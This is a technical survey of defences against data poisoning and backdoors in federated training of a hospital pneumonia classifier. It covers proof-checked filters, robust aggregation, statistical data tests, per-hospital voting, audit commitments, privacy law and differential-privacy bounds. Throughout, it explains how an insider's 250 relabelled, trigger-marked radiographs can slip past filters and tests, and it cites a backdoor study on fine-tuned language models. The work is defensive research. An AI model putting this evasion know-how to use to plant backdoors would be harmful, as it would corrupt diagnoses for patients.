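| Lancelot | Krum or Multi-Krum | Server and key centre | Distances and selection, to the key centre | About 17 minutes of computing |

The costs are extrapolations and apply to a single round.

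### Proving that the server filtered correctly

Filtering lets the server's operator drop a rival hospital's update and call it an outlier, and if the updates are secret, nobody can check whether it was one. Lesaignoux and colleagues address this with public proofs.

Each hospital scales its update to length 1. It publishes a commitment to every parameter and one to the update's original length on a notice board where nobody can delete or change anything. The server receives the actual numbers and adds up the scaled updates. It computes the cosine between each update and this sum, and keeps the updates whose cosine reaches a public threshold. It then publishes zero-knowledge proofs that it computed the cosines and applied the threshold correctly, and that it averaged exactly the updates that passed. Anyone can check the proofs against the notice board.

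The researchers chose the arithmetic to suit the proofs. A cosine involves a division and a square root, which are awkward to prove. For a threshold of 0.9, the server instead proves that

(s · u)² − 0.81 ‖s‖² ≥ 0 and s · u ≥ 0

where s is the sum and u is a hospital's scaled update. The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the minus sign. Without it, an update pointing in exactly the wrong direction, with a cosine of −1, would pass.

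The proofs hide the updates from the other hospitals and from auditors, but the server, which most privacy mechanisms are meant to guard against, sees every update in plaintext. The protocol therefore makes the server accountable but does not keep patient information from it. Lesaignoux and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address this problem. They expect some of their techniques to work when updates are hidden from the server, but they have not built such a version.

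The cosine test also doesn't measure an update's length. Hospital 8 could multiply its update by 20 and still pass, and the enlarged update would enter the final average because the server restores each accepted update to its original length. The hospitals would need a limit on each update's norm, or length, as well.

The researchers estimate that, with 100 participants and a million parameters, the server would take about 2.5 minutes to make the proofs and an auditor about 1.5 minutes to check them. In the running example, the number of parameters multiplied by the number of hospitals is twice as large, so both steps might take twice as long. The notice board would also have to receive 10 million commitments from each hospital. At about 32 bytes each, the commitments from all the hospitals would total 6.4 gigabytes per round.

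### How well the filters stop poisoning

Lesaignoux and colleagues tested their filter on handwritten characters, artificial data and tweets, with 10% to 40% of the participants corrupt. One of their six attacks changed labels at random, and the other five altered the updates. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each defence lost on average, compared with training without an attack.

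| Defence | Average loss | Variation (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| FLAegis (the group's earlier filter, impractical to prove) | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Filter with public proofs | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Median | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Krum | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Lomar | 10.4 | 18.7 |
| M3D-FL | 19.5 | 12.3 |
| SafeFL | 21.9 | 21.9 |

The average loss stayed below 4% on each of the three datasets, as the paper claims. But the plain median did practically as well, and it is a much older rule. Three more elaborate detectors, two of them published in the last few years, worked well against some attacks and failed badly against others. (Krum had some help, because the researchers told it how many participants were corrupt.)

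The table doesn't cover backdoors, because all six attacks aimed to make the model worse in general. Xia and colleagues did test a backdoor, with 10 of 40 participants corrupt. On everyday photographs, it succeeded 92% of the time against FLTrust and 95% against the private version. On pictures of clothing, it succeeded more than 99% of the time against both. Ordinary accuracy stayed normal throughout. One corrupt hospital in 20 is a much smaller share, but the result gives little reason to expect a cosine filter to stop the 250 marked radiographs, because hospital 8's update still points in roughly the expected direction.

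Attackers who know how a filter works can also adapt to it, for instance by keeping their updates within the normal range or behaving honestly in some rounds.

In one medical test, a filter made an attack more damaging. Malkani simulated a federation of four hospitals that predict heart disease and had one of them send a malicious update that stayed within the ordinary spread of the others. The attack barely lowered the worst hospital's result under plain averaging, but lowered it by 9.5 percentage points under the median. In a small group with varied data, few honest values may lie close to the median, so a slight push can move it a long way.

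Research from 2025 and 2026 makes robust aggregation look less dependable than earlier work did. Most of the earlier tests split standard image datasets among 20 to 100 simulated participants with equal amounts of data. When researchers try more attacks or use data from real hospitals, the results depend heavily on the attack and on how the hospitals differ.

### Half of the flags are wrong

Suppose a filter is much better than these and flags a corrupt update 95% of the time and an honest one only 5% of the time. In each round of the running example, it would on average produce

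- 1 corrupt hospital × 0.95 = 0.95 correct flags
- 19 honest hospitals × 0.05 = 0.95 false flags

Half of the flags are false. The filter flags at least one honest hospital in 62% of rounds. Even when no hospital in the group is corrupt, it raises an average of one false flag per round.

Repeating the test helps if the errors are random. After 100 rounds, hospital 8 would have about 95 flags and each honest hospital about 5, so they would be easy to tell apart. But a children's hospital differs from the others in the same way in every round, because its patients are always children. If the filter flags it in 90 rounds out of 100, its record looks like hospital 8's, and repeating the test has only made the false alarm more convincing.

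### When the unusual hospital is honest

The children's hospital might well look more suspicious than hospital 8, the corrupt one. Only 5% of hospital 8's images are poisoned, while all of the children's hospital's images differ from those elsewhere. If a poisoned image shifted the update as much as a child's radiograph does, the children's hospital's update would deviate 20 times as far as hospital 8's. Poisoned images may have a larger effect, since the model gets their false labels wrong at first, but probably not 20 times larger. A filter that removes one hospital per round would then remove the children's hospital and leave the backdoor in place.

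The FLTrust schemes have a milder form of the same problem. If the server's 100 reference images show only adults, the children's hospital might have a cosine of 0.2 where a general hospital has 0.8. It would then receive a quarter of a general hospital's weight under the original rule, and a tenth under the polynomial in the private schemes. Xia and colleagues chose the polynomial's shape to give less weight to updates that agree only weakly with the reference.

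No experiment in this literature seems to have included a children's hospital or a rare-disease centre. Malkani comes closest, testing simple linear models on three datasets that keep their real division between hospitals or regions: heart disease (four hospitals), breast cancer survival (six regions) and skin lesions (six centres). The table shows the models' scores, with each hospital weighted equally, when every participant was honest but the server still defended against one attacker.

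| Rule | Heart disease, accuracy (%) | Breast cancer, correctly ranked pairs of patients (%) | Skin lesions, accuracy averaged over diagnoses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no defence | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Krum | too few hospitals | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Multi-Krum | too few hospitals | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

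Krum is clearly a bad choice for such groups. On the skin images, it reduced accuracy by more than half even though nobody was attacking. The median and the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by several points on those images but helped slightly on heart disease.

The rules gave less weight to whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates, regardless of its size. In the heart study, this was the smallest hospital, a Swiss one with 30 patients in the training data. Under the median, it had about half the influence it would have had if all hospitals counted equally. In the skin study, it was the largest centre, with 53% of the images, and its influence was also about half of an equal share. Multi-Krum completely ignored one of the six skin centres.

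Weighting hospitals by their number of patients, which seems fairer, can give one hospital control of the model. If a hospital holds more than half of the records, the weighted median of every parameter is that hospital's value. In the skin study, this left the other five centres with practically no influence, and accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43%, compared with 74% under the weighted average.

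Malkani also trained models with one hospital left out and tested them on that hospital's patients. Accuracy was up to 34 percentage points lower in the heart study, and up to 42 lower in the skin study, than with the model that included the hospital. In the worst cases, wrongly excluding a hospital can therefore make the model much less accurate for its patients.

This kind of harm can be hard to see in the overall score. When Malkani left out two of the five smaller skin centres, the overall score under plain averaging fell by less than one point. Leaving out a large hospital is easier to notice. Without Cleveland, which had 41% of the heart patients, the overall score fell by 8 points under averaging and 19 under the median. When Cleveland stayed in and attacked, the score under the median was no lower than when it was left out, so the whole loss came from the missing honest data.

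Centred clipping had the lowest overhead overall. It shortens the part of an update that lies too far from a reference point and keeps the rest, so an honest but unusual hospital and a corrupt one both lose some influence but not all of it. Zhang and colleagues instead try to bring honest outliers back after a first round of filtering, but their server must be able to identify at least two participants that are certainly honest.

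A hospital may not find out that a filter has excluded it. Lesaignoux and colleagues hide the server's decisions from the hospitals because attackers could use that feedback to craft updates that narrowly pass the filter. The children's hospital can partly protect itself by testing every new shared model on its own radiographs, which never have to leave the building. If the model keeps improving elsewhere but not on children, the hospital has reason to ask whether its updates are being filtered out.

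## Checking the training records themselves under encryption, and tracing the source later

A filter that checks only model updates can easily flag the children's hospital as corrupt by mistake. The records contain clearer evidence, such as a label that doesn't match its image. The hospitals can't show one another their records, but they can prove facts about the records, check them in-house, or keep them in a tamper-evident form for a later investigation.

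### Proving summary statistics

*HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) lets organisations test one another's data before they train a model together. The simplest test is a range check, such as a rule that rejects ages below 0 or above 120. Other tests compare averages (the z-test and t-test), variances (the F-test) or whole distributions (the chi-squared test). For instance, a hospital could prove that its patients' ages roughly match the national census.

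Holmes is meant for training by secure multiparty computation, in which the hospitals compute jointly on data that each keeps secret. Running the tests in the same way would be slow, because every hospital has to take part in every multiplication. Most of the work concerns only one hospital's data, however, so that hospital can do it alone and prove that it did it correctly. The protocol has five steps:

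1. Each hospital splits its records into secret shares for the joint computation and separately commits to them for the proofs.
2. Only then do the hospitals announce which tests they want.
3. Each hospital shows that its shares and its commitments contain the same records.
4. It proves to each of the others that it calculated its averages or counts correctly.
5. If a test compares several hospitals, they feed the proven statistics into a small joint computation that reveals only "pass" or "fail".

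For step 3, the hospital adds a secret random number r, and the group draws a random number β. The hospitals then calculate r + x₁β + x₂β² + … from the shares and check the result against the commitments. With the records 1, 0 and 1, r = 40 and β = 5, the total is 170, or 69 modulo 101. If the hospital had committed to 1, 1 and 1 instead, the commitments would give 94 and the check would fail. The real modulus is close to 2⁶², so the check would miss a mismatch among 5,000 values about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. The protocol stays secure even if 19 of the 20 hospitals collude.

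Testing several characteristics at once is harder. In a set of bank records, age, job, marital status and education formed 37,500 possible combinations. A program that counts them secretly has to update all 37,500 counters for every record, because updating only the matching one would reveal the record's contents. Counting this way took about 10⁵ seconds, more than a day. Holmes instead gives each combination 200 pseudorandom values of +1 or −1, adds them up over all the records, and compares the 200 totals with those the reference distribution would produce. The totals roughly preserve the distance between the two distributions. With two parties and 82,376 records, this test took 22 seconds and the whole set of tests took 29 seconds. Running the whole set with ordinary multiparty computation was 77 to 264 times slower, depending on the number of parties.

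The checks would take the hospitals little time. With ten parties and 100,000 records each, the test of several characteristics took just under nine minutes. The time grows with the number of partners and records, so 20 hospitals with 5,000 records each should need a minute or two. This estimate applies to tables of labels and patient details, not to images. By the same timings, range-checking every pixel of 5,000 small radiographs (224 by 224 pixels) would take about 20 hours, and it would not detect poisoned images, because their pixel values are valid.

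### What the tests make of 250 false labels

Suppose the group expects 20% of radiographs to show pneumonia, and hospital 8 really has 1,000 such images among its 5,000. An insider relabels 250 of them as healthy, which leaves 750. The chi-squared statistic is then

(750 − 1,000)²/1,000 + (4,250 − 4,000)²/4,000 = 78.1

The usual limit for two categories is 3.84, so hospital 8 clearly fails. But if the insider puts the trigger on 250 images chosen at random, only about 50 of them show pneumonia, so only those labels become false. The statistic is then 3.1, and hospital 8 passes.

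Even the clear failure proves little, because an honest hospital where 15% of radiographs show pneumonia would also have 750 positive labels. Pneumonia rates surely differ by more than that between an outpatient clinic and an intensive care unit. If the group accepts any pneumonia rate from 10% to 30% to avoid false accusations, hospital 8 passes too.

A more specific test could still find the poison if the trigger corresponds to something in the table. Suppose the mark is a text stamp from one scanner, and the hospitals record which scanner produced each image. Hospital 8 would then have 250 images from that scanner with no cases of pneumonia, when the group would expect about 50. But someone has to think of testing that combination, and Chang and colleagues leave the choice of tests to the users. A mark that exists only in the pixels wouldn't appear in any column of the table.

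Attackers have to submit their data before the others announce the tests, but they can guess the obvious ones, such as a count of the labels, and prepare for them. The insider could relabel 250 healthy images as pneumonia to restore the total, though this would make the model somewhat worse and might attract attention.

Chang and colleagues measured how much corruption their tests tolerate by changing simulated values one at a time, each by a single unit, in a set of 20,000. The chi-squared test failed when about 5% of the values were corrupt, the tests of averages at about 10% and the F-test at about 13%. The 5% threshold doesn't apply to hospital 8, even though its 250 poisoned images are also 5% of its data. A false diagnosis is a different kind of change from a one-unit shift, and in a set of 5,000, the size of hospital 8's, the chi-squared test would fail only at roughly twice that share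 of shifted values.

Each test also leaks a little information. A dishonest partner could ask whether a drug's average success rate at another hospital is 0.01, then 0.02, and so on until the test passes. Chang and colleagues suggest fixing a list of permitted tests or limiting their number.

### One model and one vote per hospital

*SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) leaves poisoned records in the training data, but they can corrupt only the model of the hospital that holds them. Each hospital trains a complete model on its own images and sets some aside for testing (10% in the experiments). It splits the model and the test images into secret shares for two to four servers. The servers jointly measure every model's accuracy on the combined test images and drop any model below an agreed threshold. To diagnose a new patient, they run the remaining models on the radiograph and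 take the majority answer.

The 250 images can therefore change only hospital 8's vote. If the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the number of corrupt hospitals that could not have changed the result is at least

⌈(a − b)/2⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a vote of 15 to 5, this is 4. For 11 to 9, it is 0, since a single changed vote would produce a tie. A diagnosis is thus certain to withstand one corrupt hospital if at least 12 of the 20 models agree. This holds however well the attacker has hidden the backdoor, because the guarantee doesn't depend on finding it.

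The guarantee doesn't make the diagnosis correct. If 18 models miss a faint pneumonia, the vote is wrong even though it is safe from tampering. Chaudhari and colleagues give a separate theorem about accuracy. If every clean model errs at most a fraction p of the time, the vote is correct with high probability as long as no more than m(1 − 2p)/(2(1 − p)) of the m owners are corrupt. With 20 hospitals and a 10% error rate, up to eight hospitals can be corrupt. But the theorem assumes that the models err independently, and models trained on similar radiographs will tend to get the same difficult cases wrong.

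The experiments used no medical data. In one, 20 owners trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Under ordinary joint training with encryption, one corrupt owner with 100 marked images could make the model read every marked 1 in the test as a 7. Against SafeNet, the attack failed completely even with nine corrupt owners. A harder test, with pictures of clothing and ten owners, targeted images that the models were already unsure about. One corrupt owner succeeded on 32% of these against SafeNet, compared with 100% under joint training.

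Splitting the data costs accuracy, because each model learns from only one owner's records. Voting recovers much of the loss:

| Data | One owner's model, accuracy (%) | Vote, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 80.1 | 89.5 |
| Personal income | 77.3 | 81.4 |
| Pictures of clothing | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| Everyday photographs | 54.0 | 62.8 |
| Handwritten characters, one writer per owner | 54.1 | 79.2 |

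On the everyday photographs, a model trained on the combined data reached 65% accuracy, only about two points more than the vote. However, the vote was both correct and guaranteed safe from one corrupt owner on only 51.9% of the photographs, and from two corrupt owners on 39.8%.

Voting works badly for the children's hospital. Averaging the hospitals' updates can add its knowledge of childhood diseases to the shared model, but in a vote, 19 models trained mostly on adults can outvote the one that recognises a childhood disease, just as they outvote hospital 8's backdoor. The accuracy filter may also remove the children's hospital's model before the vote. Chaudhari and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the owners' data become more different, and they advise owners to measure accuracy at the start and choose another method if it is too low.

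SafeNet speeds up training but slows diagnosis. With four servers and a small network for clothing pictures, the encrypted part of SafeNet's training took 356 seconds, while joint training took 1,392 seconds for every pass through the data. Each prediction took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5. For ResNet-50, a common image network with more than twice as many parameters as the pneumonia classifier, a private prediction by a single model took a minute and used 6.5 gigabytes of traffic. Twenty separate models would need about 20 times as much.

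Hospitals can avoid most of this computation by all starting from the same public model and retraining only its last layer. The servers then run the shared layers once, and each additional model adds almost no computation. But a backdoor in the public model would affect all 20 votes.

SafeNet limits an attack without identifying the attacker. Hospital 8's model classifies ordinary radiographs well, so it passes the filter, and the group may never learn that one of the votes is corrupt.

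### Screening records inside each hospital

Staff at hospital 8 can look at the 250 images directly, without encryption. They can also run programs that search a training set for poison. These checks could well catch a technician who has altered records but doesn't control the screening software. If the attacker controls the hospital's computers, local screening is useless, because the attacker can skip it and report that everything is fine.

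Local screening is also less reliable when an attacker spreads the poison over many hospitals. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in language models that several honest organisations fine-tune together, where outsiders have planted poisoned examples in the data the organisations collect. With ten organisations and 10% of each one's data poisoned, an existing detector run separately at each site found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples. The backdoor still worked 22% to 92% of the time, depending on the model and the attack. At one site, the detector missed all the poison, and at another it flagged many clean examples.

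In ProtegoFed, sites work together to find poisoned examples. Each site computes a gradient for every example, applies a discrete cosine transform (which JPEG compression uses to separate broad patterns from fine detail), and clusters the results. Poisoned examples tend to fall into the same cluster because the model learns the same simple rule from all of them, "trigger means this answer". A site with little data, or mostly poisoned data, may not be able to tell which cluster is clean, so each site sends its cluster centres to the server, which clusters them to give every site a common reference. Zhao and colleagues report that the method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack's success to almost zero.

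It may work less well on radiographs. A language model's normal answers vary widely, so a group of examples with one fixed answer stands out. In the pneumonia classifier, thousands of clean images at each hospital already share the answer "no pneumonia". The poisoned share of the data could also be much smaller. If an attacker spread the 250 images over all 20 hospitals, each would have 12 or 13, about 0.25% of its data.

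The cluster centres are averages computed from patient records, so they may leak information too. Zhao and colleagues also assume that every site and the server are honest, but a corrupt hospital could send a false centre to mislead the other sites.

On the other hand, screening removes individual records. If the group expelled hospital 8, it would lose 4,750 good radiographs along with the 250 bad ones.

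### Tracing a wrong diagnosis to its source

If radiologists discover a year later that the shared model keeps missing pneumonia on marked images, the insider at hospital 8 may already have restored the original labels. To make such changes detectable, every hospital can commit to its data before training. It calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each record together with a secret random number, the label, the name of the person who last changed it and the time of the change. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one 32-byte fingerprint remains, which it publishes. Changing one label later would change the final fingerprint.

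*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that uses short commitments to link training, predictions and audits under multiparty computation. Its central component is an efficient check that the data someone enters into the computation match an earlier commitment. Auditors can therefore confirm that they are examining the records that trained the model and the model that made the diagnosis, without seeing either.

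A commitment shows only that a record has not changed since the hospital made the commitment, not that the label was true. If the insider altered the 250 images beforehand, the commitment preserves the false labels, which an investigator will later need as evidence.

Tracing the error takes a further calculation. Take a marked radiograph that the model wrongly called healthy, and let g be the gradient of the model's loss on that image when "no pneumonia" counts as the right answer. A hospital's update Δ changes this loss by approximately

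(g · Δ)/20

and a negative result means that the hospital pushed the model towards the mistake. In a model with two parameters, let g be (2, −1). If hospital 8's update is (−0.4, 0.2), the change is −1/20 = −0.05. If hospital 3's is (0.1, 0.1), the change is +0.005. Adding up these values over all the rounds, with a new g each time, shows which hospital contributed most to the error. The approximation is rough, because each update changes the model by more than an infinitesimal amount.

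The hospitals could do this calculation under encryption and reveal only the name of the largest contributor. They should not publish the individual values, because attackers could use them for membership inference.

An audit of this kind requires a good deal of storage:

- Each hospital keeps its 5,000 images, their labels and the record of changes exactly as they were at the time of training. It also keeps the random numbers that open its commitments and its own 100 updates, about 4 gigabytes.
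- The server keeps the shared model from each of the 100 rounds (another 4 gigabytes), the list of participants and the version of the software.
- The hospital that made the diagnosis keeps the radiograph, the model's answer and the model's version number.

If some patients later have their records erased, the group can no longer examine those records. It can still verify the others as long as the hospital keeps the fingerprints.

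The group also has to decide who may start an audit. If anyone could, someone might submit a patient's radiograph as a supposed misdiagnosis and learn from the result where that patient was probably treated. The group could require a documented misdiagnosis and the consent of 11 of the 20 hospitals, and enforce the consent rule by splitting the decryption key among all 20. No hospital should be able to veto an investigation of itself, but hospital 8 holds its own records and could refuse to supply them. The hospitals could deposit encrypted copies with one another before training, or agree in advance that any hospital that refuses must leave the group.

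The largest contributor to an error is not necessarily an attacker. If the misread radiograph shows a child, the calculation may well point to the children's hospital, because its updates have the most effect on how the model reads children's radiographs.

### Does privacy law block the search?

The strongest claim that privacy law shields poisoners comes from Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, the preprint of their 2026 article. They imagine an attacker who pays 200 to 500 people to visit doctors over 12 to 18 months and tell scripted stories about their symptoms. AI software writes the stories into the patients' records, and the hospitals later train their models on them. Nobody breaks into a computer, and every visit really takes place. The argument then runs as follows:

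1. To notice that the visits are coordinated, someone has to compare the records of many patients.
2. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibit this comparison without the patients' consent or a legal cause.
3. Establishing a legal cause requires evidence from the comparison.

In the preprint, Abtahi and colleagues conclude that this is a "catch-22" that no technology can resolve. In the peer-reviewed version, they still call it a legal paradox but acknowledge that both laws allow some processing for health care operations and security. They now describe the difficulties as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers".

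The first premise is convincing for fake patients, who may each visit a different clinic, but weaker for the 250 radiographs, which are all at one hospital. Staff there can compare the radiographs without involving any other institution, and an inspector can search the finished model for a trigger without opening any records.

The second premise is too strong for the United States. HIPAA's Privacy Rule allows a hospital to use its own patients' records without their authorisation for "health care operations", which section 164.501 of the regulations defines to include quality assessment and auditing, including fraud and abuse detection. Giving identifiable records to another hospital for that hospital's operations is harder, because both must normally have a relationship with the patient. But hospitals may hire a contractor to combine their records and analyse their operations. HIPAA's Security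 Rule requires hospitals to protect electronic records from improper alteration and to review their system logs regularly. A hospital that looks for 250 suspicious label changes is therefore doing roughly what the Security Rule requires.

The argument is stronger in Europe. Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal basis for any processing of personal data, and consent is only one of six. Another is legitimate interest. Under Recital 49, processing data for network and information security is a legitimate interest if it is strictly necessary and proportionate. This includes protecting the integrity of stored data against malicious acts, which arguably covers poisoned labels. However, public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, so many public hospitals would need a different basis.

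Using health data also requires one of the exceptions in Article 9, which do not include legitimate interest. The closest exceptions concern the management of health services, the quality and safety of health care and medical devices, and scientific research. All three depend, at least in part, on EU or national law, so a check that is lawful in one country may lack a clear basis in another. Abtahi and colleagues also cite Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A program that flags an image for a radiologist to review again hardly makes such a decision, but one that refused patients appointments might.

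The third premise fails in many cases, because people can suspect poisoning without comparing patients. A radiologist may notice a series of missed pneumonias, a scan of the model may reveal a trigger, or a log may show that one account changed 250 labels in a night. The fake-patient attack would leave fewer such clues.

The article's practical point still stands. Abtahi and colleagues write that most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. If a hospital's lawyers refuse to approve a search, the hospital can't look for poisoned records that way, even if the law allows it.

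Encryption does not remove the need for a legal basis. Computing on encrypted or secret-shared records is still processing under the GDPR, at least for the hospitals that hold the originals. A single share that is meaningless on its own may not count as personal data for the server that holds it, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. In the United States, the health department treats a cloud company that stores encrypted patient records as bound by HIPAA even if it has no key. Encrypted checks help legally mainly because they reveal very little, which makes it much easier to argue that a search is necessary and proportionate.

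### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". It also covers attacks on pre-trained components, which it calls model poisoning, a term that has a different meaning in federated learning. The article prescribes no particular test, so Abtahi and colleagues are partly right that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices. A manufacturer could choose Holmes, local screening or something else, but would have to justify the choice.

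A pneumonia classifier would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices.

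## Differential privacy as a limit on what poisoned records can do

An insider can pass a label count, a norm proof or an outlier filter by keeping the changes inconspicuous. Differential privacy applies the same limit to every record's influence on the finished model, so it works without detecting which records are poisoned. The limit is strong for one poisoned record, but it weakens quickly as the number grows, and with 250 it usually guarantees nothing.

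### The definition

A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one protected unit, and for any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The probabilities come from random noise that the procedure adds during training. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ, often about 1 in 100,000, allows for rare outcomes that break the e^ε limit.

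Suppose the protected unit is one radiograph, ε is 1 and δ is 0. If a model trained without a certain radiograph has a 10% chance of missing another patient's pneumonia, training with it can raise that chance to at most 27%, an increase by a factor of e (about 2.72). Differential privacy protects against membership inference because this limit makes it hard to tell from the finished model whether the radiograph was in the training set. The limit also holds if the radiograph is poisoned, so an attacker who controls only that image can't raise the chance of a missed pneumonia above 27%.

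### Clip, sum, add noise, count the budget

The usual way to train a neural network under this guarantee is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch, in which every image has the same small chance of being included.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each image and clips it, which means shortening it to a length C if it is longer.
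3. It adds up the clipped gradients.
4. It adds random noise to each parameter's total, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC. The number σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the result by the batch size and moves the model accordingly.
6. An accounting program adds the step's privacy cost to the running total.

For example, with C = 1 and σ = 1, a batch of three images might give a two-parameter model the gradients (3, 4), (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.6, 0). Only the first is longer than 1, so the program shortens it from length 5 to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8). The three gradients then add up to (0.3, 0.4). If the noise is (−0.7, 0.5), the total becomes (−0.4, 0.9), which the program divides by three to get the step.

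Clipping ensures that adding or removing one image changes the sum of the gradients by a vector of length at most 1. The added noise is about as large, so someone who sees the result cannot reliably tell whether the image was included. In a batch of three, the noise also obscures what the model should learn. Larger batches help because the gradients add up while the amount of noise stays the same.

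Every further training step reveals a little more, so the total privacy loss, ε, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps when each step reveals little. Suppose the 20 hospitals train for 1,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 2, and each step uses about 1,000 of their 100,000 images. The total ε is then about 0.6 for a δ of 1 in 100,000.

### One image, one patient or one hospital

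A privacy budget ε is hard to interpret unless the designer states the unit it protects, such as one image or one patient. If the unit is one image, the guarantee for a patient with three radiographs in the dataset weakens from ε to 3ε. To protect patients, a hospital should treat all of a patient's images as one unit.

The choice also determines how many units the attack involves. The 250 poisoned radiographs count as 250 units if the guarantee covers images, perhaps 100 if it covers patients and some of them had several scans, and one if it covers hospitals.

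Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, study protection for single records and for whole participants. The two differ in who has to be honest. To protect single images, each hospital's own software clips the gradients and adds the noise, and the guarantee assumes that even an attacker runs this software properly. The assumption is reasonable for a technician who alters records but not for someone who controls the hospital's computers. To protect whole hospitals, the server clips each update and adds noise to the sum, so a hospital that multiplies its update by 50 gains nothing beyond the limit. (Under secure aggregation the server can't clip what it can't see, and a norm proof would have to take over that job.)

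### What the bound allows 250 records to do

The limit for several records follows from the limit for one. A clean training set can be turned into one with k poisoned records by changing one record at a time. With δ = 0, each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε).

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a theorem about attacks. They give the attacker a cost, which is low when the finished model does what the attacker wants. If the cost is never negative and δ is 0, then

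expected cost with k poisoned records ≥ e^(−kε) × expected cost without poisoning

In the running example, let the cost be 1 when the model finds pneumonia on a marked radiograph and 0 when it doesn't, so the expected cost is the chance that the model finds the pneumonia. Suppose this chance is 90% without poisoning. With ε = 1, one poisoned record cannot lower it below 33%, and five cannot lower it below 0.6%.

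The other half of the theorem, which covers negative costs, gives a tighter limit for a single record. One poisoned record can raise the chance of a miss from 10% to at most 27%, so the model still finds at least 73% of the cases.

The table shows the factor e^(−kε) for three budgets.

| Poisoned records | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.0028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
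| 250 | about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ | about 10⁻¹¹ | 0.50 |

With 250 records and ε = 1, the model could miss practically every marked case without violating the theorem. To keep the factor at one half, the hospitals would need an ε of about 0.0028 (ln 2 divided by 250).

Like a very tight norm limit, such a small budget would also keep the model from learning to recognise a rare disease. Suppose 250 of the radiographs show such a disease, and a model trained without them recognises it 10% of the time. With ε = 0.0028, including them in training could raise that rate to 20% at most.

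Ma, Zhu and Hsu also calculate that an attacker must change at least (ln τ)/ε records to cut the expected cost to 1/τ of its original value. Reducing detection from 90% to 9% therefore requires changing at least three records at ε = 1 and 24 at ε = 0.1.

These figures assume that δ is 0, which DP-SGD does not achieve. A positive δ weakens the guarantee because the possible damage from the rare exceptions grows with each poisoned record. With ε = 1 and δ at 1 in 100,000, the theorem no longer rules out a detection rate of zero once the attacker has 12 poisoned records.

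### Counting more carefully

Part of the weakness comes from using a single pair of ε and δ, which only roughly describes how much the noise hides and becomes less accurate when scaled up to a group of records. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces the pair with a privacy profile, a curve that gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. The method analyses each mix of added and removed records separately, combines the curves for all the training steps numerically, and calculates whether the model's answer could change.

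The gain can be considerable. With the earlier settings (ε of about 0.6) and a radiograph that 99% of models trained this way would read correctly, Xie and colleagues' formula, which uses the single pair, guarantees that the majority answer survives three added or removed images. According to the paper, DP-SGD with small random batches behaves much like a simple Gaussian mechanism. A rough calculation on that basis gives about 13 images, roughly four times as many but still far below 250. Altering an image counts as one removal and one addition, so 13 changes correspond to six altered images.

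The 2026 method also covers the trigger, the mark an attacker later adds to a test image. The person who issues the certificate normally has only clean test images, so the method adds noise to the test image as well as to the training. It then certifies the answer against a limited number of changed records combined with a limited change to the image. That limit may cover a faint mark but not a large, conspicuous one.

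The same analysis covers voting among models trained on separate parts of the data. Its result agrees with SafeNet's rule that one corrupt hospital cannot change a prediction that 12 of 20 models agree on.

Certificates of this kind require a lot of computation, because the guarantee concerns the average behaviour of randomly trained models, and estimating that average means training many of them. Testing R changes also means checking R + 1 separate cases. The paper's experiments used handwritten digits and small everyday photographs, and according to the paper, the guarantees can reduce accuracy.

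### Attacks can fail when the guarantee is empty

A successful attack may not exist even when the bound allows for one. The theorem has to hold for every learning method that satisfies differential privacy and for every possible set of poisoned records, including sets that nobody knows how to construct.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu looked for such attacks in experiments. One used six measurements from each of 310 orthopaedic patients, and the attacker wanted a simple model to classify ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. The attacker knew all the data and the learning method, and altered up to 100 records. The attack succeeded even with ε = 0.1. But in all the experiments, the attacks achieved less than the theoretical bound allows, either because the bound is too pessimistic or because better attacks exist.

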